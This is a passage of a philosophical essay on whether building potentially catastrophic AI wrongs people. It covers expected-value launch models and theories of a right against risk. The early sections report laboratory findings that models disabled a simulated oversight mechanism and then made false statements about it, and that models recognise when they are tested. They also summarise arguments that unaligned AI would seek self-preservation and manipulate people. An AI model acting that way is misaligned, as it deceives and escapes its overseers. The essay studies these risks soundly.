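# Rights-Based Verdicts on Building Potentially Catastrophic AI

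## What it means to risk everyone's life, and what a right against risk is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the effort to build more capable ones. Several leaders of that effort have signed a public warning that AI could cause human extinction, and they continue to build it. The moral argument about their choice is partly about whether the good that advanced AI brings will outweigh the harm. It is also about rights, namely whether building such systems wrongs the people whose lives it endangers, even if no catastrophe occurs, and what those people or their governments may do about it. Rights-based arguments about AI draw on an older, unresolved debate in moral philosophy about whether people have a right not to be exposed to danger by others.

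### What developers are building, and how it could kill people

Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind explicitly aim to build AI that exceeds human performance at most cognitive tasks. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier development, so theirs is a critic's account. They expect the companies' work to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. They believe this poses a catastrophic risk, which is a chance that AI kills all or a large share of humanity.

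They regard loss of control as the default route. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need abilities that let them undermine human control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans, and a propensity to use those abilities harmfully. People would also have to deploy them where they had the access to do damage, for instance in energy grids or cloud computing.

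Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, briefly argues why a machine would have such a propensity. Human intelligence is a product of imperfect evolution and is probably far below the maximum possible, and thinking is information processing, which silicon can carry out as well as neurons can. So a machine could vastly surpass people in the abilities that matter for taking over the world, though Häggström thinks how soon this could happen is the most debatable step. Unless developers align the machine's goals with human values, it may form very different goals and rank them above human welfare, and almost any goal would give it reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Häggström does not think the lack of a body would contain it, because AI agents already act over the internet and a sufficiently manipulative system could get people to do its physical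 work.

Researchers have seen small versions of the underlying failure in experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another laboratory study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about what they had done. Predicting human extinction from such results is an extrapolation. Some experts find it plausible, while others reject it because they expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Opinions on the probability vary greatly.

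Someone who wants to kill many people could misuse an AI that remains under human control to help make a biological or chemical weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after they could not rule out that the models would help novices do this. Nobody knows exactly how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still hinders such attempts. Misuse and loss of control raise different questions of blame, because in misuse another person's deliberate crime comes between the developer and the deaths, while a loss of control may involve no such person.

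On 30 May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to make "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of the three companies that Barnett and Scher name. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, also signed, but leaders at Meta did not. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. The list in the center's *Statement on AI Risk* also includes two co-founders of xAI and the chief technology officer of Microsoft.

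The statement contains no probability estimate and no admission that building AI is wrong. A signatory could consistently believe that the risk is real, deserves a great deal of work, and is worth running. But the signatories can no longer use ignorance of the risk as an excuse, just as a driver who has told the passengers that the brakes are faulty can't claim not to have known.

AI has advanced a good deal since 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading systems now pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine and answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists do. By the time of the report, the length of task that AI agents can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models also regularly recognise when evaluators are testing them, which makes the tests harder to trust. The report draws on evidence published before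 December 2025, so its judgement that AI could not yet bring about a loss of control applies to the models of that year, which are less capable than those of late 2026.

### Claim rights, infringements and side constraints

Saying that developers *wrong* people means that they fail in a duty they owe to those people, not only that they act badly. Philosophers express this with claim rights, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) defines this way: A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty *to A* to do it. An employee has a claim to her wages, so an employer who withholds them wrongs her in particular, and she has a complaint that a passer-by does not. Some claims need no contract and hold against everyone, such as a child's right not to be abused. The right not to be killed is usually thought to have this form.

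A liberty is the absence of a duty. Anyone may pick up a shell on the beach, for example, because nobody has a duty to leave it there. When developers assert a right to do research, they mean partly that they have no duty to refrain and partly that others have a duty not to interfere, but the first does not guarantee the second. People also have the power to waive their claims by consenting. A householder who invites a neighbour in gives up, for the evening, the claim that the neighbour stay out. Similarly, a boxer does not wrong an opponent by hitting him, because the opponent has consented to the fight.

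Acting against someone's right is sometimes permissible. Suppose a starving man takes a pie cooling on somebody's window sill and eats it to stay alive. He may well have acted permissibly, but he should apologise to the owner and pay for the pie if he can. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson would say he *infringed* the owner's right but did not *violate* it, because violating a right means acting against it without sufficient justification. So a finding that frontier developers infringe people's rights would not by itself settle whether they act wrongly. They would have to justify their actions, and perhaps make amends afterwards.

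Robert Nozick, the American philosopher whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) revived the theory of natural rights, held that rights are side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of having fewer rights violated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes his central case, in which one person may not kill an innocent person even when nothing else will stop a murderer from killing three others.

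This view rests on the separateness of persons. Someone may sensibly accept a painful hour at the dentist to avoid years of toothache, because the same person suffers the pain and enjoys the benefit. Nozick denied that a harm to one person is balanced in the same way by benefits to others. Utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total well-being, draws no moral distinction between running a serious danger oneself for some gain and putting somebody else in that danger for the same gain. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* counts this as a problem for the theory. But Nozick left open whether side constraints still hold when respecting them would permit what he called "catastrophic moral horror", and many who believe in rights agree that some evils are great enough to override them. When extinction is at issue, critics can appeal to that exception because AI might cause a catastrophe,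 and developers can appeal to it because AI might prevent others.

### Pure risk and the problem of paralysis

A risk imposition is an act that exposes other people to a chance of harm they did not choose. Philosophers call it a pure risk when it turns out to harm no one. For example, a drunk driver speeds past a pedestrian and misses her by a few centimetres, but she never notices. She suffers no injury or fright, yet the driver still seems to have done something to *her*. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, makes this point with a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person. Smith identifies signs that an act infringes somebody's right: the pleasure it gives could not justify it, others may use force to prevent it, and the state may punish it. These signs are also present in the drunk driver's case.

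One explanation of the pedestrian's complaint is that exposure to risk harms her after all. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021) examines this possibility. Some philosophers argue that the exposure does harm her, because it frustrates her interests or diminishes her autonomy. If they are wrong, her complaint needs another basis, and the natural candidate is a right against the risk itself.

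Häggström recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them judged this very unlikely, though their report ended with a call for further work. The test went ahead in July 1945, and physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire. If the test put everyone at risk, the risk consisted in what its organisers had reason to believe at the time. The same holds for AI. Frontier developers have so far imposed either a pure risk of extinction or no risk of it, so the claim that they have already wronged people by endangering them with extinction depends on whether pure risks can wrong anyone.

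Theories of rights have difficulty with risk. If people have a right only against actual harm, the probability that an act will kill or injure them does not matter by itself. A drunk driver who got home without hitting anyone then infringed nobody's right, and whether he was infringing one as he drove depended on where a pedestrian happened to step. Such a right gives no protection until the harm is done. That is tolerable for ordinary accidents, since a court can make the driver pay, but after extinction there would be no court and nobody to compensate.

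A right against any risk at all, where *p* is greater than zero, would count against nearly everything people do, because nearly every act carries some risk to others. In Smith's example, a man who makes toast creates a chance in the order of one in billions of a fire that kills his neighbour. Driving to work and cooking dinner also carry risk. If nobody may ever infringe a right, nobody may do any of these things. This difficulty is called the paralysis problem, and Holm (2016) discusses it in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*.

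Rights theorists have several ways out, each with a drawback. They can say that the right covers only risks above some threshold, but then they must say where the threshold lies and why. They can say that making toast permissibly infringes the neighbour's right, but then a wish for breakfast is enough to outweigh a right, which makes rights look weak. They can demand compensation from whoever imposes a risk, but this works badly for death. Nozick himself thought that where compensation is impossible, as it is for killing, nobody may infringe a person's right without that person's consent. *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* also proposes that everyone has a right against exposure to risk, which gives way when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's own advantage, with road traffic as the obvious candidate.

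Holm concludes that thresholds and compensation both have significant practical problems, and that paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk until someone gives an adequate account of the threshold. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, is more hopeful that an ethics based on rights can say which risks are acceptable. The difficulty also applies to AI, but it may be narrower than it looks. A critic of frontier development needs a principled reason why a chance of killing everyone is forbidden, and a good enough estimate of that chance to apply it, but does not need a right that covers everyday risks such as those from toasters.

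### The question, and six answers to it

Whether building such AI wrongs people now does not settle who may do what about it. Protesters who hold a rowdy demonstration beside a Remembrance Day service may be acting wrongly, yet others may have no right to force them to stop. Likewise, developers could be acting wrongly even if neither the law nor a private citizen had a right to stop them by force.

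Consequentialists, who judge acts only by the value of their actual or expected outcomes, would weigh the deaths AI can be expected to cause against the lives and other goods it can be expected to bring. Defenders of a right against risk hold that endangering everyone infringes a claim that each person has today, whatever happens later. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject, and on one contractualist view people may share even a grave risk if it is fair to each of them. Others appeal to consent, or to Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means, and object that developers are risking lives they have no right to risk. On a libertarian view, developers have rights too, and anyone who wants to restrict their research, trade or speech must justify the restriction. Some who accept that the technology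 is dangerous argue that a careful company should build it before a reckless one does.

These positions differ partly on how likely catastrophe must be before building becomes wrong, and on whether the loss of people who would otherwise have been born counts. They also differ on whether it is permissible to stop the work through law, public resistance or force before anyone has been harmed.

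## The case for weighing expected benefits against expected deaths

Consequentialists compare what would happen to people if developers built superintelligence with what would happen to them if nobody did. Even without it, about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and nearly everyone alive now will be dead within a century. The philosopher Nick Bostrom does not dispute that AI could cause human extinction. But *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) concludes that extinction would have to be very likely before the people alive today would be better off without the technology.

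### The surgery analogy and the go/no-go rule

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without surgery, the patient runs a small risk of dying each day, and the risk adds up until he dies. Surgery carries a much higher risk of death on the operating table, but if it succeeds he gains many years in better health. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence that shared human goals could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so if humanity refused to build it, people would keep dying from those causes. He thinks this comparison fits better than some critics' comparison to Russian roulette, because anyone who declines to play roulette walks away unharmed.

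He works from a person-affecting view, which counts only what is better or worse for people who exist or will exist anyway. His simplest model offers two options, which are to launch superintelligence now or never to launch it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and stays there. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

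(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The 97% threshold depends mostly on the figure of 1,400 years. If success adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing resists treatment, the condition becomes (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the threshold drops to about 33%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, each of the 60 years counts double and the threshold rises to 67%. Even a 33% threshold would permit a gamble with everyone's life that most people would find alarming. But the 97% threshold is no more reliable than the evidence for the medical assumption behind it, and nobody has yet shown that any technology can hold human mortality at the level of a 20-year-old's.

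### Choosing the date

Developers can also wait, and use the time to make the system safer. Bostrom therefore lets the probability of catastrophe shrink by a fixed fraction each year while people go on dying at the present rate. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the extra safety is worth more than the lives lost in the meantime. In symbols, let *p* be the current risk of a launch, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate now (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after success (1/1,400). A further year of work improves a person's chance of surviving the launch by about *r* × *p*, and it also gives them a year of ordinary life. Against this, they run a risk of *m*₀ of dying before a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − *p*. The two sides balance when

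*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

and the best policy is to launch once the risk has fallen to that level. The formula gives these waiting times, in years:

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 0 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 5% | 32% | 0 | 8.8 | 18.0 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 |
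| 50% | 3% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

In the model, an early launch is best when safety progress is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk, or very fast, because the work is soon done. A long wait is best only when progress is in between and the initial risk is high. The risk that remains at launch is more troubling than the length of the wait. If safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year, the best launch date in the model still carries a 32% chance that everyone dies.

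Two refinements move the launch date in opposite directions. If people value years of life less the further off they are, discounting them at 3% annually, the distant centuries that success would bring lose much of their value, and it makes sense to be more careful with the life they already have. With a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after success is also twice as good as life now, delay postpones something better, and the wait shrinks to 6.7 years. But with the same discount rate and pace of safety work, launching immediately is never optimal in the model at a risk above 34%, however good life after success would be, because people who stand to gain so much have good reason to wait until the risk is lower. Bostrom also considers people who value a tenth century of life less than a fifth decade. They wait longer, but not dramatically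 so.

In Bostrom's more elaborate models, safety work goes fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use its abilities. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also test the system, they should launch only when the tests go well, rather than commit to a date in advance.

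The best launch date depends on the person. A sick 80-year-old may have no chance of benefiting from a launch in ten years, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time. A breakthrough against ageing that did not depend on superintelligence would greatly reduce the harm of waiting. He thinks a launch 50 years from now might make sense if people became confident that such a breakthrough would remove 90% of age-related decline within five years.

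### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom does not offer these models as policy advice, because nobody can simply choose the launch date. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones. It might push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or require enforcement that becomes oppressive. If chips and algorithms kept improving while the training of new systems stopped, AI abilities could jump suddenly and more dangerously when the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban. He is least worried about a leading developer pausing to use its lead for precautions, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up, but he notes that current leads are a few months.

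Two economic models from late 2026 give more encouraging results for pauses that work as intended. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts the probability of global catastrophe at 80% if the leader and its follower race. The probability falls to 6.7% if both comply with a two-year pause, and to 2.3% if both comply with a three-year pause. It is 29% if the leader pauses alone and does safety research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) describes a laboratory that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path, reaching each stage no more than a year late. The probability of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of control, is 8% for this laboratory, compared with 75% if it develops at full speed.

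Neither model refutes Bostrom's warning, because the first assumes compliance and the second depends on safety research being productive enough, and Gan says nobody has measured that productivity. The 75% figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. But the models show that a consequentialist who starts from a high estimate of the risk can have a strong reason to slow down, even if AI's users lose some benefits. Gan estimates that loss at 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

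### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs extinction mainly against income. He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for every year it runs. In his model, society should keep it running as long as the extra growth is worth more than the expected loss of life. Americans currently value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, so the 1% risk is as bad for them as losing 6% of consumption, while the growth brings 10%. As people get richer, they value their lives more highly relative to consumption, and they should switch the AI off when the ratio reaches ten.

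How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, which economists call log utility, the ratio climbs slowly. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being instead approaches an upper limit as people grow rich, then in one standard version society stops after four and a half years, with incomes 57% higher and a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never switch the AI on in either case, because 2% times six exceeds the 10% gain. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures for illustration.

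In a second model, all the danger comes at once, when society adopts the AI. With the same upper limit on well-being, Jones finds that a risk of up to 4.9% is acceptable for 10% growth. Even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only to 7.1%. But if the AI also halves mortality, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk at 10% growth rises to 29%. Extra years of life do not lose their value as extra money does, and they can be weighed directly against the chance of dying. The case for running a large risk therefore rests mainly on medicine, as it does for Bostrom. On these numbers, those who expect AI to bring chiefly wealth should be much more cautious.

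Jones's more recent paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), gives some reason to expect the dangers of AI to arrive before the benefits. Jones thinks AI may well accelerate growth, though the tasks machines still cannot do will hold the economy back, like the weak links in a chain. But an attacker needs to break only one link, for example by using a powerful AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

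Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, also asks what society should pay for safety if AI is coming anyway. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual output per person. In his March 2025 draft, a 1% extinction risk justifies spending 15.8% of national income every year for a decade if spending can remove half of that risk. When he varied the assumptions across ten million simulations, the average was 8.1%. The best amount was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. These figures all leave out the value of future generations.

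### A tiny risk to eight billion people

Weighing expected benefits against expected deaths sets no fixed limit on the risk that developers may impose. With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, although in fact either everyone or no one would die. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $80 billion. If a company took this risk to release a slightly better product a few weeks early, a consequentialist would condemn the decision about as strongly as one that was certain to kill 8,000 people.

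But 8,000 people die of all causes about every 68 minutes. If superintelligence would prevent most of those deaths, building it a few hours sooner would justify the same one-in-a-million risk. At a 10% risk, the expected toll is 800 million, or nearly 13 years of deaths at the present rate. Someone who believed that ten more years of safety research would remove the danger should then wait, since about 620 million people would die in that time. If the research needed 15 years, over 900 million would die during the wait, and it would be better to build now.

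Consequentialist reasoning therefore does not always support developers. It can rule out a risk far smaller than any that critics of frontier AI have in mind, or justify a far larger one, depending on what people stand to gain and what else they could do. The total can also be positive when many people face the danger and others take the profit, because it does not reflect who gets the gains. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a paper in financial economics, considers AI development whose winners could in principle compensate the losers. Households that cannot buy shares in the AI companies may still have good reason to veto it, because they might never receive the compensation.

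### Utilitarians inside AI companies

*Suicidal Compassion*, an essay published on the commentary site AI Frontiers on 9 September 2026, argues that this style of reasoning endangers humanity when people who work on AI hold it. The essay criticizes total utilitarianism, which adds up the well-being of every being that can feel, human or not. If AI systems could feel, and could turn electricity into pleasure more efficiently than humans do, the greatest total might come from a world full of blissful machines with no people in it. The essay warns that utilitarians in AI companies could be tempted to release systems that take control from humans, if they thought those systems would use the future better.

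The evidence that anyone in the industry would act this way is thin. The AI Frontiers essay relies on family and social ties between Anthropic's leaders and founders of effective altruism, which it describes as aligned with utilitarianism. It also cites one researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they believe AI will be morally superior. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction, but argues that they might risk it, because nobody can control the outcome precisely enough to guarantee humans a place.

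The charge does not apply to Bostrom's 2026 argument, which counts only people and includes no blissful machines. Consequentialists can also reply that their method often recommends far more caution than governments now show. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis, with no appeal to the distant future, already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's results on spending support the same conclusion. This answers the claim that weighing costs and benefits leads to recklessness, but the theoretical worry remains. A total utilitarian would still have to accept the replacement of humanity if that produced more total welfare, and many people regard that as a reason to reject the theory.

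### Preferences that outlast a life

People care about more than how long and how well they themselves live. Critics of Bostrom's paper pointed out in online discussion that parents want their children to flourish, and that many people want the world not to end or want to go on living in a world they understand. A planner who maximises years of healthy life leaves all this out. It is as if the surgeon decided on the operation by consulting a table of survival rates and never asked what the patient wanted. (A real patient also has to agree to the operation, but that complaint is about consent.)

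Bostrom replied that the paper does discuss concern for others. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, but they may prefer an earlier one for hers, so the effects could roughly cancel. He agreed that people also have preferences about the survival of humanity, which would need a separate analysis. He treats the person-affecting view as one element of a more complicated ethics, not the whole truth, and thinks it useful to work out what each element implies by itself.

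One critic answered that this choice decides the result in advance, because if only present people's welfare matters and only AI can give them very long lives, then of course they should gamble. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations, so the view is closer to actual politics than one that counts future generations. This doesn't settle the matter, because a person can care much less about the future than about the present and still think human extinction much worse than eight billion separate deaths. Someone who thinks so should accept less risk than Bostrom's models allow. Bostrom himself notes that even very long delays can be best on a view that counts future generations.

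### Killing 97% of people for certain

In a footnote, Bostrom remarks that the probability of doom in his model could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A critic responded by imagining a machine that could give 3% of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97% today. Average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, compared with 40 without the machine. The machine therefore passes the go/no-go rule, yet almost everyone would call using it mass murder. The rule counts a 97% chance that everybody dies and the certain death of 97% of people equally. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should think the gamble is worse, since the certain killing would leave some people to carry on. If that killing is an atrocity, it is hard to see how the gamble could be acceptable.

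Bostrom answered that the simple rule was meant to show only that life expectancy goes up, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that the later models add considerations it omits. This answer is weaker than it seems. The critic replied that the same comparison works at any level of risk, including the 32% at which the basic timing model would launch. Jones's models share this feature. In his conclusion, Jones acknowledges that they treat the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and that many people's instinct to treat the two differently could lead to lower limits on acceptable risk.

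Another of Bostrom's replies was that the certain killing would leave a few people with enormous lives and the rest dead, even if a lottery chose the victims and everyone had the same chance beforehand. People who object to unequal outcomes have a reason to mind that more than a gamble in which everyone shares the same fate. He also suggested that going out and killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences of the two match on every measure.

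This last reply defends the conclusion by abandoning consequentialism. If it matters who does the killing, and not only how many die, then the argument for launching cannot rest on arithmetic alone. The reply also suits a government deciding whether to step in better than it suits the developers. A government that doesn't step in allows someone else's progress to continue, while the developers are building the system and would have a direct hand in any deaths it caused.

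## The case that endangering everyone infringes everyone's rights

If it matters who does the killing, it may also matter who creates the danger. The people in danger may then have a complaint against whoever creates it, even if the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. Fortune (2026) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, accusing governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Philosophers of risk have used Russian roulette as an example for decades, and their disagreements about it bear on how much Russell's comparison can prove.

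### The sleeping victim

A man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping woman's head and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, and she never learns what happened. He did her no harm, but he infringed one of her rights by the signs that Smith lists. One of these signs is that a bystander would be justified in using force to stop him.

It is hard to say what the right is. Bowen (2022) argues in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* that being at risk is not itself harmful, or is harmful only in a small range of cases. If the woman found out the next morning, she might be frightened, buy a lock or move house. Those would be real harms, but they would come after the risk and might never happen. Unlike the sleeping woman, the public has heard about the danger from the heads of the AI companies, and some people are frightened. But the complaint can't rest mainly on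 fear, because a company could then remove it by keeping quiet.

Bowen also explains why theorists would find it convenient if risk were a harm. Many theories tie the strength of a right to how badly its holder would fare if others ignored it, which is why a right against torture is stronger than a right against a slap. The sleeper fares no worse than before, so on these theories her right would seem to have no strength. Most theories of self-defence also limit force in proportion to the harm it averts, and in her case there is no harm to avert.

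The obvious remedy is to base the strength of the sleeper's right on the death she might have suffered. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of a harm of ten units then counts as much as a certain harm of one unit. On this measure the sleeper's burden is a sixth of a death, which is enough to support a strong right without claiming that the risk hurt her.

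### Any risk, or only a high one

McCarthy defends the Risk Thesis, which holds that everyone has a right that others not impose any risk of harm on them. The main alternative is the High Risk Thesis, on which the right covers only risks above some threshold. Smith argues that both go wrong in simple cases.

The Risk Thesis implies that the man who makes toast infringes his neighbour's right, which is a problem for the thesis. The High Risk Thesis avoids this implication, which seems a clear advantage of the threshold.

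But suppose the threshold is one in 500,000, and the man again plays Russian roulette on sleeping people. This time he picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The chance that he kills his victim is one in 600,000, so the High Risk Thesis implies that he infringes nobody's right. With enough revolvers, he could bring the risk below that of making toast. He still may not do it for fun, and Smith thinks a bystander could use force to prevent it, perhaps even extreme force.

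Thresholds face a second difficulty when many people share a danger. Suppose a landowner wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. Dumping it in a pond would give one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, while dumping it in the river would give each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between those figures, only dumping in the pond infringes a right, so the landowner should choose the river. But if the risks are independent, the chance that somebody downstream comes to harm is about 63% (Smith puts it at 64%). A company could apparently escape all complaints by spreading a danger across enough people to keep each person's risk below the threshold. Stockholm University's project description *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights* traces this objection to the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, who argued that rights theories would recommend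 spreading danger thinly.

The Risk Thesis gives a better answer here. The river involves a million infringements and the pond only one. McCarthy suggests that the million people's rights combine into a stronger constraint, but admits that nobody has a good theory of how rights combine.

### What it takes to justify a small risk

To allow for everyday risks such as making toast, McCarthy denies that infringing a right is always wrong. An infringement is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person whose right is infringed, and the good required rises with the burden. Ordinary driving needs little justification, while speeding needs a reason such as getting a critically injured passenger to hospital. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation is so dangerous that no amount of good would make it permissible, outside special cases such as self-defence.

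Smith finds it jarring that, on this view, a wish for breakfast can override a right. McCarthy replies that people probably already take risks to others too lightly, especially tiny risks to very large numbers of people, and that the discomfort may be left over from the mistaken idea that rights are absolute.

A pair of cases is harder for the theory. A man drives in the country every Sunday for pleasure, and each drive has a one-in-a-million chance of killing Jones, who lives near the route. The man could get the same pleasure by playing Russian roulette on Jones with one bullet in a million chambers. The risk and the benefit are equal, but only the drive seems permissible. McCarthy suggests that intentions explain the difference, since the roulette player intends to put Jones at risk while the driver only foresees the risk.

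If that were right, it would help AI developers, who would resemble the driver because they foresee a danger to everyone but do not want it. Smith has a good counterexample. A man's toaster is broken, and someone offers him a slice of toast if he plays low-risk roulette on his neighbour. He wants only the toast, but if he accepts he is hardly better than a man who plays for the thrill. Conversely, someone who makes toast purely to expose his neighbour to a tiny risk of fire is spiteful, but the neighbour would not be permitted to break his fingers to stop him.

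A company that regrets the danger but wants the product is uncomfortably similar to the man who wants only toast. Its lack of ill will does little to settle whether its conduct is justified. It may have far better reasons than he does, such as curing diseases, and those reasons may or may not justify what it does.

### Normalcy instead of probability

Smith thinks the problem is how both sides understand risk. They equate an act's riskiness with the probability that it causes harm. Smith proposes a second measure: how abnormal the harm would be, meaning how much special explanation the harm would need beyond the act itself.

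If the sleeper dies, the death needs no special explanation. The bullet had to be in some chamber, and it was as normal for it to be in that one as in any other, however many revolvers the man chose from. Similarly, any given lottery number is very unlikely to win, but needs no special explanation if it does. But if a neighbour dies because a man made toast, people will want to know whether the wiring was faulty, what caught fire, and why he didn't put it out.

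Ranking possible worlds, the complete ways things might go, by how abnormal they are makes the idea more exact. The most normal worlds have rank zero. The abnormality of a harm is the difference in rank between the most normal worlds where somebody performs the act and the most normal worlds where the act causes the harm. This difference is zero for roulette and large for toast. Under Smith's Normic High Risk Thesis, people have a right that others not act in ways that make harm to them insufficiently abnormal. With a suitable threshold, even the man with 100,000 revolvers infringes a right, while the man with the toaster does not.

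In the river case, the answer depends on whether an illness would need special explanation. If people downstream normally use the water, and the dose they receive can vary up to a dangerous level, it would not. The landowner then infringes a million rights, and the river is worse than the pond. But if high fences and the threat of prosecution keep people away from the water, a victim would have had to trespass, which does need explaining. In that case the landowner might infringe nobody's right, even if there is still a 64% chance that someone gets in and is harmed.

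Smith acknowledges that some people will find this hard to accept, but answers that only the original Risk Thesis could make the river worse in every version of the case, and that those who insist on that verdict should look for a reason outside individual rights. Smith also has only a speculative justification for the proposal, which is that someone who makes toast is not fully responsible for a resulting death because faulty wiring or a gas leak contributed to it, whereas the roulette player is fully responsible however small the chance of death.

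On this view, a developer would be less responsible for misuse than for a loss of control, because a terrorist who uses an AI system to make a weapon is a little like a trespasser at the river.

### AI at 10%, at 1% and at one in a million

Some people in the industry put the danger far above the levels at which these theories disagree. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, quotes Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Wilkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* that Paul Christiano of the OpenAI Foundation's board sees perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI kills people, enslaves them or otherwise ends normal life within a year.

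The table applies each view to three levels of risk, measured as each person's chance of being killed. It uses the threshold of one in 500,000 that Smith picks for the sake of argument.

| View | 10% | 1% | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Thesis | Infringes everyone's right and is very hard to justify | Infringes everyone's right and is hard to justify | Infringes everyone's right, though each claim is light |
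| High Risk Thesis | Infringes everyone's right | Infringes everyone's right | Infringes no one's right |
| Normalcy | Infringes everyone's right if catastrophe would need little special explanation | Same test | Same test |
| Right against actual harm only | Infringes rights only if people die | Same | Same |

Imposing a 10% risk of death on someone is like playing Russian roulette on them with one bullet in a ten-chamber revolver. The risk is 100,000 times what the Sunday driver imposes on Jones. A threshold high enough to allow it would also allow people to do this to sleeping strangers, which would defeat the purpose of the right. At 1%, a defender of thresholds would have to allow the same game with a hundred chambers, which is scarcely better.

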